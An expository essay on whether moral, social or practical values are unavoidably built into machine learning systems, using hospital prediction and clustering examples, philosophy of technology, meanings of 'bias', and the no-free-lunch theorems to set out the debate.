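# Whether Values Are Embedded in the Design of Machine Learning Systems

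## How machines learn from data and what is in dispute

Machine learning is a branch of computer science in which a program works out a rule from examples, instead of following a rule that a programmer has written in full. Banks use such rules to score loan applicants, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and chatbots run on them. A number of philosophers and computer scientists hold that nobody can build a learning system without making choices that rest partly on moral, social or practical values, and that these choices affect what the system produces. They reject the idea that the rules are more objective than human judgement because they come from data. The public is also divided. *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), by the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, starts from a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 40% of respondents thought that programs could make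 decisions free of human bias and 58% thought that programs would always reflect it.

### Data, models and loss functions

A hospital might keep an electronic record of every admission, including the patient's age and sex, diagnoses, laboratory results, drugs and procedures, each with a time. Its doctors want to predict, at the end of a patient's first day, whether that patient will need intensive care on the second. The records already show which past patients went to intensive care, so a program can look for what distinguished them from the others.

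The past admissions are the training data. In a table of this data, each row is one admission, or training example, and the input columns (age, heart rate, potassium level) are the features. The column to predict, "intensive care on day two, yes or no", is the target variable, and a patient's entry in that column is their label.

A model is a rule that turns features into an output. It may be as short as "answer yes if the heart rate is above 120", or it may be a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose result depends on thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2025) describes learning as selection. People draw up a set of candidate rules, usually from experience and knowledge of the subject, and the program uses the data to pick one that should predict well on new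 cases. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take a single shot. A small group may not include a good archer, but in a very large group some poor archer will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck and be chosen.

To pick a rule, the program needs a score. A loss function is a formula that scores how bad an output is, and training is the search for a rule with a low average loss. If h is the rule, xᵢ the features of patient i, yᵢ that patient's label and ℓ the loss function, then the quantity to bring down, over n patients, is

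(1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(h(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)].

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss the share of answers that are wrong. According to Seldin, the loss function encodes how much the user cares about different kinds of mistake. The textbook's example is a fire alarm. A missed fire costs the owner a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, while a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade. The owner of a house worth 10,000,000 kroner would need a different table of losses.

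Writers on machine learning use the word "algorithm" for two things. A learning algorithm is the procedure that takes training data and returns a trained model. The trained model is a fixed rule that turns new inputs into outputs. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), a philosophical paper on the present dispute, illustrates the difference with a 1989 system that read handwritten digits on American mail. The learning algorithm used labelled images of 16 by 16 pixels to set a neural network's parameters, and the network with those settings was the trained model. Two hospitals could run the same learning algorithm on their own records and end up with different trained models. The two senses are easily confused. Sterkenburg notes that the philosopher Justin Biddle, who charted the points at which values enter such systems, uses "algorithm" first for the learning procedure and, by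 the end of the same section, for its result.

A model with a low loss on its training data may still do badly on new data. For example, a rule that gives each patient the label of the most similar past patient makes no mistakes on its own training data, because each patient's closest match is their own record, but it may err often on new patients. Developers therefore hold some data back. They fit candidate models on a training set, compare them on a validation set and estimate the best one's error on a test set. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) uses hospital electronic health records (EHRs) from 228,508 patients for training, 28,560 for validation and 28,538 for testing. Seldin warns that calling data a test set does not make it one. A developer who dislikes the test result, tries another method and keeps whichever did better has used the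 test data to choose between them, so the error estimate is no longer unbiased.

### Predicting a label

The intensive-care question is a case of supervised learning, which means learning to predict a label from examples that already carry the correct one. Someone has to define "correct" before the system can make any predictions. Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Before Training*, studied almost exactly this question, among many others, using hospital data. They left out patients who had already been in intensive care on the first day, and counted the answer as "no" if the second day's record showed no admission to intensive care.

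*Clinical phenotypes and risk stratification for limb-threatening outcomes in acute compartment syndrome* (Cheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the decisions more fully. In acute compartment syndrome, pressure builds up inside a compartment of muscle and cuts off its blood supply. The researchers collected the records of 1,475 patients from five medical centres and trained models to predict two outcomes, death of muscle tissue and amputation. They had to make at least the following decisions.

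- Whose records to use. They excluded, for instance, patients who had lost the limb before admission and those with large gaps in the core data.
- What the label records. Two clinicians judged whether muscle had died from its colour, bleeding and ability to contract, as surgeons had documented them.
- Which features to admit. The researchers dropped information that clearly arose after treatment, but in the main analysis they kept three treatments, among them early transfusion, whose timing relative to surgery the records did not show.
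- How to divide the data. They split by hospital, so that no centre supplied patients to both the training data and the final outside check.
- Which learning algorithm and which weights. In one amputation model each amputation counted about nine times as much as a case without one, to offset the rarity of amputations.
- Where to draw the line between "high risk" and "low risk". They took the cut-off that maximised the share of true cases caught plus the share of non-cases correctly cleared.

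### Sorting patients into groups

Now suppose the hospital has no particular outcome in mind and wants to know what sorts of patients it treats. It could use unsupervised learning, which finds structure in unlabeled data. The structure may be a set of groups, in which case the task is called clustering, or a compressed description that keeps the main patterns in fewer numbers. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) calls unsupervised learning "less well defined" than supervised learning.

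Clustering needs a measure of how different two patients are. Suppose one patient is 40 and has a creatinine level (a blood marker of kidney function) of 80, and another is 60 and has a level of 280. The raw differences are 20 for age and 200 for creatinine, so creatinine would dominate the measure. If the analysts first rescale each variable to run from 0 to 1 across its range in the data, say 20 to 100 years for age and 50 to 1,050 for creatinine, the differences become 0.25 and 0.2, and the two variables contribute about equally. The average of the two differences, 0.225, can serve as the distance between the patients.

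Cheng and colleagues used a distance of this kind on the same records from which they predicted amputations, this time with 115 variables and with the outcomes hidden. Their program chose k patients as representatives so that every other patient was as close as possible to one of them, then grouped each patient with the nearest representative. The researchers had to choose k themselves. They compared values from two to six on several statistical indices, on group size and on how well clinicians could interpret the result, and chose five, which they call a "pragmatic balance". They named and described the groups afterwards.

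Other teams make these choices differently. In *Clinically distinct metabotypes of pediatric MASLD identified through unsupervised clustering* (2026), a study of children with fatty liver disease, the researchers used only ten variables, which they chose for their association with the disease, their availability in ordinary practice and their use in earlier studies of adults. They sorted the children into three groups because most of the methods they used to choose the number indicated three. In both projects, people chose the patients, variables, scaling, distance measure, clustering method and number of groups before the clustering began, and they still had to interpret the results.

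### Predicting the next entry

The same hospital can also treat each record as a sequence and train a model to continue it. This is self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict one part of the data from another. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) explains that the training signal comes from the data themselves, so no one has to label them. Many writers therefore classify the method as a form of unsupervised learning.

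At each point in a patient's history, the model gives a probability to every entry that could come next, and the entry that did come next serves as the label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that entry. The loss is about 0.69 if the probability was 0.5 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. *Zero-shot Medical Event Prediction Using a Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2025) describes the parallel with language models, the systems behind chatbots, which use the same arithmetic on words instead of diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory codes.

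Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, did this with the records of 118 million patients, filtered from a database run by Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software. Their largest model has a billion parameters. Given a patient's history, it simulates a possible future by generating one event at a time and adding each to the record. The researchers use many such simulations to estimate, for example, the chance of a stroke within three years. Across 78 tasks, the models generally matched or beat supervised models built separately for each task, though they fell short on outcomes for patients with high cholesterol.

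Here too, developers make many decisions before training. They divide each record into units, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary, and must decide what becomes a token. A common method sorts every laboratory value into one of ten bins, each holding the same number of values. Lee and colleagues point out that potassium readings of 5.5 and 7.0, which are both too high but not equally dangerous, will probably fall in the same bin, and that no later step can recover the difference. Developers must also decide how to represent time. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* uses data whose developers removed the original timestamps and inserted tokens for the intervals between events. Developers also choose which events to keep. When Lee and colleagues converted their records to a format that medical experts had designed for intensive care, the number of training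 tokens fell by 71.4%. Developers also choose the size of the model, the length of training and, after training, the questions they use the simulated futures to answer.

Another method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from the rewards and punishments that follow its actions.

### The disputed claim

Nobody in the debate denies that people make the decisions just listed. The disagreement is over what kind of decisions they are and how much hangs on them. "Value" in this context means a moral, social, political or practical good, such as fairness, safety or low cost, as distinct from accuracy and other qualities that people prize for the sake of knowledge. The claim that values are embedded in machine learning has three parts:

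1. Presence. Every learning procedure contains value choices, which people make when they set its objective, select its data and decide what counts as success.
2. Influence. Those choices shape the outputs.
3. Scope. Presence and influence hold for unsupervised methods too, and for self-supervised ones, as well as for methods that learn from labels.

One can accept one part and reject another. A hospital might choose the cheaper of two learning algorithms that give identical predictions, in which case a value is present in the choice but does not influence the predictions. An analyst could also change every group by rescaling the laboratory measurements for purely statistical reasons, and no moral or practical value need have prompted that choice.

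Johnson defends a strong version of the claim, on which even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could not produce a value-free algorithm of the sort people use on real data to make decisions about others. A footnote extends the argument to supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. The idea also appears outside philosophy. Sterkenburg quotes a 2023 textbook by the computer scientist Simon Prince, which tells students that machine learning models "are deeply value-laden". The opposing view is that values enter through the data and through how people use the results, while the learning in between is a technical matter. A bolder variant, which *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rejects, holds that "data-driven" models are free of human preconceptions because they start from no theory of their subject. Sterkenburg takes a position between these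 views, arguing that designers often have good reasons that are purely epistemic, meaning that they concern truth and knowledge, and that some arguments for the strong claim reach their conclusion too quickly, but agreeing that other values come in as well.

Methods without labels look like the hardest case for the claim that values are embedded in design. In the supervised use of the hospital's records, it is easy to identify the person who decided what to predict and which answers were right. When a program groups patients or guesses the next entry, nobody has told it the right answer, so the result can seem to come from the data alone, which is a large part of the appeal. *Automated phenotyping of patients with non-alcoholic fatty liver disease* (2020), another attempt to sort liver patients, used an unsupervised method partly because it might reveal something unexpected. It also notes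 that finding the best clustering algorithm remains an open problem because there is no objective measure of performance.

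## What it means for values to be embedded in a system

"Value-laden", "biased" and "algorithm" each have several meanings in this debate, and the claim that values are embedded in machine learning is obvious under some of these meanings and doubtful under others. Suppose an analyst rescales every laboratory result before sorting a hospital's patients into groups. Two colleagues may disagree about whether the rescaling is value-laden only because they use the term differently. One calls it value-laden because doctors will use the groups to decide on treatment, and the other denies this because the analyst was thinking only about statistics.

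### Two kinds of value

The best-known list of epistemic values, the qualities people prize for the sake of knowledge, comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In 1977 he named accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as standard criteria for choosing between theories. In a line Sterkenburg quotes, Kuhn wrote that these criteria work "not as rules, which determine choice, but as values, which influence it". Two scientists may accept the whole list and still choose different theories, since the simplest theory may not be the most accurate.

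By a common convention, a choice is "value-laden" only if it relies on non-epistemic values, such as fairness or low cost. An analyst who picks a model purely because it should predict best for new patients relies on accuracy, an epistemic value, so the choice is not value-laden in this sense. It would be if the analyst gave up some accuracy for a model that costs less to run. Some philosophers deny that there is a firm line between epistemic and non-epistemic values.

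### Four ways a choice can involve values

Sterkenburg takes the statement that an algorithm is value-laden to be a statement about the choices of the people who designed it. There are several ways for a value to bear on a choice, and Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, distinguishes four:

- Cause. Someone's holding the value influences the choice, even if the person who makes the choice does not share the value or know about it.
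- Affected good. The choice promotes or damages something of value in the world, whatever anyone intended.
- Motivating reason. The value is what moves the person to choose as they do, consciously or not.
- Justifying reason. The value counts in favour of the choice, whether or not the person had it in mind.

A value can cause a choice without motivating it. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, gives the example of the US National Institutes of Health, which in 2015 began to encourage researchers to collect data on sex and analyse the sexes separately, because it was concerned that biomedical research had long excluded female organisms. That policy has since shaped the choices of many scientists, including some who had no thought of equality. Choices can also affect things that people value. Ward describes a team of meteorologists whose model of storm surges becomes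 the basis for evacuation orders. Their modelling choices affect whether people survive, even if the team cared only about getting the forecast right.

The motive for a choice can also differ from its justification. Sterkenburg repeats Ward's example of a politician who owns a nursing-home company and votes to expand health benefits for elderly people in order to profit. The politician publicly cites inequalities in health care, which do count in favour of the vote even though they did not motivate it.

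On either of the causal readings, the claim that machine learning is value-laden is true but nearly trivial. A hospital builds a model because it wants to save lives or money. Every later decision follows from that one, even the choice of file format, so values are part of the causal history of each. The reading in terms of affected goods is just as easy to satisfy. If errors can harm people outside the laboratory, then choices that make errors more or less likely affect something of value. Ward makes both points about science and calls the second "basically tautological". Sterkenburg applies both to machine learning, except for algorithms studied only in the abstract. Neither point distinguishes methods that use labels from methods that do not, or helps determine whether the designers could have decided on technical grounds alone.

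Particular causal claims can still be informative. In *Science and Values*, Ratti and Russo argue that scientific methods can promote values that nobody had in mind when choosing the methods, and they cite Ward's remark that it can be surprising which choice advances which value. A hospital already knows that how it groups patients affects them, but it would learn something if it found that one way of scaling the laboratory results put most of its poorer patients in the group that doctors see last.

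The general claim becomes more specific when it is about the reasons for design choices, which can be motives or justifications. Motives give it little support, because they vary from one designer to the next, and a designer who cares only about accuracy is at least conceivable. Justification is more promising, but a value can support a choice without being necessary to justify it. Suppose a small model is cheaper to run than a large one and also predicts better for new patients. Its low cost is a reason to choose it, but its better predictions would be reason enough. Anyone who thinks that values are unavoidable has to show that some choices can't be adequately justified on epistemic grounds alone. Ward interprets one well-known argument this way. The argument starts from inductive risk, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from evidence and causing harm as a result. Ward thinks it makes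 most sense as a claim that scientists need values to justify the choices that run this risk.

Whether values are embedded in a choice made by coin toss depends on the reading. Suppose the evidence favours neither of two models and the analyst tosses a coin. If the models treat patients differently, the choice still affects patients, but no moral or practical value moved the analyst to pick one model over the other. A wish to save time may have prompted the toss, in which case a value influenced the choice indirectly. On Ward's view, the analyst avoids appealing to values only by declining to justify the choice at all.

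### Whether a thing can embody a value

Ward's categories apply to choices, but people also say that a finished system has values in it. Philosophers of technology have argued about such statements for decades, mostly using bridges, knives and guns as examples.

In a 1980 essay, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that artefacts can have politics in two ways. First, someone can design a thing to settle a political matter. Winner's famous example is Robert Moses, a New York planner who supposedly built the bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses in order to keep Black people who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Second, a technology can require certain political relationships, or at least suit them well. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, puts the common practice of maximising average accuracy in this second class because it suits a policy of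 serving the majority first. For example, with 900 patients from one group and 100 from another, a rule that is right for 95% of the first group and 60% of the second has an average accuracy of 91.5%, which is higher than that of a rule that is right for 90% of both.

The bridge story is doubtful, and Joerges concludes in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that it is false. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that this doesn't necessarily matter. Most philosophers who argue against the neutrality of technology take it to be the thesis that artefacts cannot embody moral values, and a merely possible example is enough to refute that thesis.

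The fullest defence of neutrality comes from Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. If artefacts embody values in any sense worth discussing, people must be able to identify the values by examining the artefacts.
2. People cannot do this.
3. So artefacts embody no values, or do so only in a trivial sense.

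For the second step, Pitt imagines a drawing of one of Moses's bridges and asks where on it the value is. The drawing gives numbers for the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and neither looks like a value. One could ask the same question about a trained neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers. The "trivial sense" in the conclusion is that engineers weigh risks and costs in every decision, so a bridge contains values only in the way that every product of human decisions does.

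Miller rejects both premises. A value can be present without being easy to see. Bars that divide a city bench into single seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, and they work so well partly because hardly anyone notices what they are for. Such a value can still be identified. Under Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if it needs a certain feature to perform a value-laden function well and nothing else would reasonably justify that feature. Miller also denies that the point is trivial, because artefacts outlast the decisions behind them. A bridge can stay low after attitudes change, and organisations keep old software running for decades after the people who understood it have left.

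Miller's test is hard to apply to machine learning. Designers can often give another reasonable justification for a feature, that it makes the predictions more accurate, and the test is then inconclusive. Heyndels agrees with Miller that technology can be value-laden but finds Miller's replies to Pitt unconvincing. According to Heyndels, Pitt's challenge seems unanswerable only because it treats an artefact as a mere physical object, with properties such as height and weight. People make artefacts to do things, so a proper description of an artefact must include its function. People can then investigate that function, and with it the values it serves or harms.

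The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes proposed stricter conditions in 2014. A thing embodies a value if its designers made it for that value and if, because of its design, using it tends to promote the value. A sea dike meets these conditions for safety. A badly made pacemaker does not meet them for well-being, because it fails to help. A bread knife does not embody killing, even though it can kill, because nobody designed it for that. Van de Poel later extended the account to AI systems, noting that a system that keeps adapting after its release may stop promoting a value its designers had built in.

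These accounts differ most over side effects. A news recommender might steadily narrow what each reader sees, although nobody wanted this. For Pitt, the system contains no values, and responsibility lies with people. Under van de Poel and Kroes's conditions, the system does not embody the harm, because the harm was not part of the design. But van de Poel adds that once such harm becomes systematic, the designers have a duty to redesign the system, and that until they do, it fails to embody the opposite, positive value. Intention does not matter under Winner's second criterion, so the system could be political if it suited some arrangement of power. Heyndels holds that harmful functions can make an artefact value-laden even if nobody intended them. Miller treats side effects mainly as evidence. For example, a camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's may reveal what its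 makers had silently assumed about their customers.

None of this settles the question about machine learning. A single example, such as a sea dike, is enough to refute the view that artefacts cannot embody values. But the claim that every learning procedure contains value choices is universal, so its defenders need an argument that covers all such procedures, not just many examples, however troubling.

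### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is systematic error. An estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions of the study would be higher or lower than the true figure. One common source is a sample in which some people were more likely to be included than others. Stinson's example is a survey whose organisers pin the sign-up sheet near the top of a notice board, so tall people are more likely to take part. If the survey measures height, the average will be too high, but this error does not necessarily wrong anyone.

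Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead a learning algorithm to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. For example, one algorithm may classify patients by a single cut-off in heart rate, while another may give each new patient the label of the most similar past patient, and the two will disagree about some new patients. The term does not imply prejudice. According to Sterkenburg, Johnson also uses "bias" in a morally neutral way, to mean the assumptions that any inference from limited data needs, and so is not claiming that every algorithm is prejudiced.

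The third meaning is the everyday one, unfair treatment. In 1996 the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote that a system discriminates unfairly if it denies people a good, or assigns them a bad outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". This definition looks to outcomes, so a system can be biased even though its designers meant no harm. Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted such biases by origin:

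- Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers, and usually dates from before the system.
- Technical bias comes from technical limits and decisions, such as a screen too small to show every option or a crude formal version of a vague concept.
- Emergent bias appears in use, often because the users differ from the people the designers had expected, as when a system gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

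Stinson finds these categories too coarse. The smartphone app Street Bump detected bumps in the road during car journeys and reported them so that a city could decide where to send repair crews. Wealthier neighbourhoods have more smartphones, so they stood to get more repairs. The cause could be existing inequality, a technical dependence on certain phones, or a mismatch between expected and actual users. Stinson prefers to ask separately where in the system the bias arises and who, if anyone, is to blame for it. Finding bias in the data does not establish that the people who gathered the data were careless.

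Systematic error becomes unfair treatment when it affects some people more than others and something important depends on the result. Stinson cites blood-oxygen monitors that manufacturers calibrated for lighter skin and that often missed dangerously low oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. But even a very simple algorithm can treat people unfairly without any error in the data.

### Alphabetical order and the meanings of "algorithm"

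People use the word "algorithm" for at least five things:

- A piece of pure mathematics or logic, considered apart from any use.
- A set of rules for carrying out a particular task.
- A learning algorithm.
- The trained model that a learning algorithm returns.
- A deployed system, meaning the software together with the organisation that uses it and the people it affects.

Much of the disagreement over biased algorithms comes from people using the word "algorithm" differently. Those who dismiss the idea by saying that mathematics cannot be racist have the first meaning in mind, while critics usually mean the last. Stinson notes that a 2019 bill in the US Congress had "algorithmic" in its title, but its text dealt with automated decision systems such as facial recognition by the police. Stinson chooses the second meaning, which is close to normal usage in computer science. Under that meaning,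 judging an algorithm includes judging its task, so the same rules can be fair for one task and unfair for another.

The rule "put names in alphabetical order" favours nobody when considered only as a rule about letters. It is harmless at a conference registration desk where staff send A to F to one queue and G to M to the next, because everyone gets the same badge at about the same time. But if there are too few badges and staff hand them out in alphabetical order, the people at the end go without, and this would affect some ethnic groups more than others. Stinson calculated from 2000 US census figures that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of those who identified as white.

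Something like this happened in the Toronto area in the 2020/21 school year. School boards assigned online pupils to classes in alphabetical order, then took longer than planned to hire enough teachers. The classes at the end of the alphabet still had no teachers when term began, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson contrasts this with a university exam in which the last students in alphabetical order, about 80 of them, sat in a separate hall. All but one were Asian, but their hall had the same desks, paper and lighting as the others, so the sorting did not disadvantage them.

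The pupils' names were correct and no sample was involved, so the problem could not be fixed by correcting the data, the usual remedy of those who hold that only data can be biased. There is also no sign that the boards wanted to disadvantage anyone. In Ward's terms, the choice of alphabetical order affected a good, two weeks of schooling, without a corresponding motive. The rule embodied no disvalue under van de Poel and Kroes's conditions, but it discriminated unfairly under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition.

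A defender of neutrality can accept all these facts and say that alphabetical order is neutral and that the boards used it badly. The facts do not refute this reply, because it uses the first meaning of "algorithm" and Stinson uses the second. But if only the rule apart from every task is neutral, we can learn nothing from its neutrality about any system that people use. Similarly, a learning algorithm, such as a general method for adjusting the parameters of a neural network, may favour nobody as described in a textbook, but the question is whether it remains neutral when a hospital gives it a loss function, a set of records and a purpose.

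### Weak, moderate and strong versions of the claim

With these distinctions in hand, one can state the claim about machine learning in three strengths.

The weak version is that non-epistemic values helped bring about every learning system in real use, or that the system's outputs affect things people care about. This is true for the same reasons that the causal readings are trivial. It is also compatible with a purely technical design process. A hospital may start a project because it wants to save lives, for example, but that goal may not help anyone choose between two loss functions.

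The moderate version is that anyone who builds a learning system for a real problem must make some choices that epistemic reasons alone cannot adequately justify, and that at least some of these choices change the outputs. Many other choices may be purely technical. Sterkenburg comes close to the first of these claims when he argues that putting epistemic reasons into practice inevitably brings in other values. The moderate version could hold for one family of methods and fail for another, so it needs to be tested separately for prediction from labels, clustering and compression, and language models. In each case, a critic could try to show that epistemic reasons settle every choice, or that the choices they leave open do not affect the outputs.

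Johnson asks whether values are "constitutive of the very operation of algorithmic decision-making", and the strong version of the claim is that they are. Non-epistemic values would then be part of the inference itself, so neither perfect data nor a designer without worldly interests could keep them out of a system that people use for real decisions, whether or not it is trained on labelled data. This version would be false if epistemic reasons alone could justify every design choice in even one learning procedure in real use.

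## Why data alone do not settle what is learned

The best-known argument that covers every learning procedure comes from the philosophy of science. It starts from underdetermination, the fact that more than one general conclusion fits the available data, and it has four steps:

1. Any set of data fits many generalisations, which disagree about new cases.
2. So a learning algorithm needs assumptions that go beyond the data.
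3. Purely epistemic reasons cannot supply or justify those assumptions.
4. So every learning algorithm is value-laden.

Few people in the debate deny that data leave a gap that assumptions have to fill. The dispute is about whether filling it requires moral, social or practical values.

### Hume's problem

A list of facts about last year's patients contains no facts about next year's, so anyone who draws a conclusion about next year's patients has added something to the list. The popular idea of objectivity that Johnson begins with leaves out this addition. The philosopher Louise Antony named that idea after *Dragnet*, an American television series whose detective wanted "just the facts". A learning system can seem objective in this sense because it works from raw data, without speculation or emotion.

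The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked what could justify drawing conclusions that go beyond the evidence. In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. An inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, called an induction, carries no such guarantee. Someone who has cut open a thousand apples and found seeds in all of them may still find none in the next. One could settle for saying that the next apple probably has seeds, but as Johnson stresses, Hume also asked why the past apples should make even that probable. It is logically possible that the world will change tomorrow. Replying that nature is uniform, so the future will resemble the past, is circular, because the only evidence for this is that the future has resembled the past so far, and relying on that evidence uses induction to justify induction.

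Assuming that the future will resemble the past is not enough, because it could do so in many ways. Suppose that every patient in the records with a low oxygen level was over 60 and went to intensive care. A 30-year-old with low oxygen resembles those patients in oxygen level but not in age. The principle that similar cases turn out similarly can't help predict whether this patient will need intensive care until someone decides which similarities count.

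Like any formal method of induction, machine learning needs conceptual or theoretical resources before it can infer anything. Some enthusiasts have hoped that it could draw conclusions without any theory. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, traces that hope to an untenable idea of scientific objectivity.

### Eight kinds of patient

Computer scientists reached the same conclusion in their own way. *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, a 1980 report by Tom Mitchell, is an early statement of it. "Biases" here means inductive biases, and a small example shows why a program needs them.

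Suppose a hospital records three yes/no features of each patient: a fast heart rate, low blood pressure and low oxygen. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Suppose also that these features fully determine whether a patient will need intensive care. A rule for predicting this must answer yes or no for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The hospital has seen five combinations. Patients with none of the three signs did not need intensive care, and neither did patients with only one. Patients with a fast heart rate and low blood pressure but normal oxygen did need it.

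These five labels eliminate all but eight of the 256 rules. The remaining eight give the same answer for every patient in the records and differ only on the three combinations missing from them. For each missing combination, four rules predict yes and four predict no, so a majority vote among all eight would always tie. To make a prediction for any of these combinations, a program has to favour some rules over others, and the records cannot determine which.

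Here are three rules that fit the records perfectly:

- The count rule answers yes if the patient has at least two signs.
- The pair rule answers yes if the patient has both a fast heart rate and low blood pressure, whatever the oxygen level.
- The exact-match rule answers yes only to the one combination that led to intensive care before.

The table lists the eight possible sets of correct answers for the three unseen combinations, and how many each rule would get right under each set.

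| Heart rate and oxygen | Blood pressure and oxygen | All three signs | Count rule | Pair rule | Exact-match rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| no | yes | no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

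Each rule averages one and a half correct answers out of three, the same as guessing by coin flip. Any other set of three answers would have the same average, because it would be right about all three combinations in one row, two in three rows, one in three rows and none in the remaining row.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. The version for supervised learning covers only inputs outside the training data and scores each answer as right or wrong. If there are two labels and every possible situation gets equal weight, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half.

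Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use a small example to illustrate the range of methods the theorems cover. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the earlier bowls, whether the next will be good. Each bowl is either good or bad, so there are eight possible histories, and there are 128 possible prediction methods. Each method is right every time in exactly one history and wrong every time in exactly one other. This holds for a method that expects a third bad bowl after two bad ones, a method that expects a good bowl after two bad ones, and a method that always predicts a good bowl.

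Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he applies this result to scientists. If two scientists choose in different ways from the same set of favourite algorithms, each way of choosing is itself a learning algorithm, so the theorem gives no reason, before any assumptions are made, to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's. The same reasoning applies to cross-validation, a standard method that repeatedly holds back part of the data and picks the algorithm that does best on the part held back. By Wolpert's reasoning, this method has no better justification than picking the algorithm that does worst.

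Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the equal weights, which amount to assuming that nobody can learn anything. In the hospital example, equal weights on the eight rows give a patient with low blood pressure and low oxygen a 4 in 8 chance of needing intensive care. If a patient with a fast heart rate and low oxygen then arrives and needs intensive care, four rows remain, and in two of them a patient with low blood pressure and low oxygen needs it too. The chance is still one half, and no number of further patients would change it.

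Unequal weights give a different result. Suppose the count rule's row (yes, yes, yes) has half the total weight and the other seven rows share the rest equally, at 1/14 each. The chance of a yes for a patient with low blood pressure and low oxygen then rises from 10/14, or about 0.71, to 8/10 after the new patient. The hospital has learned something about one kind of patient from another. Equal weighting is itself a strong assumption. The computer scientist R. Bharat Rao and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, described it in 1995 as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

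Wolpert answered that other weightings do favour some algorithms, but as many favour any given algorithm as favour its rival, so anyone who relies on a particular algorithm has to show that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert is the one who needs to give a justification. They reply that his answer only moves the problem up a level, because it gives equal weight to all the weightings. They also question whether it makes sense to assign a probability to a whole learning situation, as if such situations were drawn at random.

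A weaker theorem, which requires no weights, is that any algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In the first row of the table, the count rule gets nothing right and the exact-match rule gets everything right. In a standard textbook, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove a version for algorithms given no more than half of the possible inputs. Each of these algorithms has an expected error of at least a quarter in some situation where another algorithm would make no errors. The philosopher Gordon Belot has proved related results for predicting endless sequences. Some algorithms are better than others at this task but none is best, because for every algorithm there is another that succeeds in all the same situations and in some others.

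At this stage, the argument from underdetermination needs only the weaker theorem. However a learning algorithm handles unseen inputs, it will suit some possible worlds and not others, and the designers cannot tell from the training data which world they are in. They need a reason for their choice, but the theorem does not restrict what kind of reason it can be.

### Dotan's argument from the theorem

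Many philosophers think the reason must involve more than the pursuit of truth. The value-free ideal is that only epistemic values should play a part in drawing conclusions from evidence. In *For Values in Science*, Brown reports a near consensus that this ideal is untenable among philosophers of science who specialise in the role of values. New defences of the ideal still appear regularly.

Much of the case against the ideal consists of examples. Dotan points out in *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values* that these often come from politically loaded or practical fields, such as social science and environmental studies. A defender of the ideal can answer that those fields are special. A theorem is harder to dismiss in this way. In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that non-epistemic values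 are essential "regardless of human limitations and regardless of the subject matter".

Dotan argues that if we assume nothing about the problem, all hypotheses that fit past data have the same expected accuracy, so we cannot use accuracy to choose among them. Choosing by another epistemic value, such as simplicity, would then need a justification that does not depend on accuracy. But simplicity is usually counted as epistemic because simpler hypotheses tend to be more accurate. Dotan concludes that non-epistemic values are the natural way to provide that justification.

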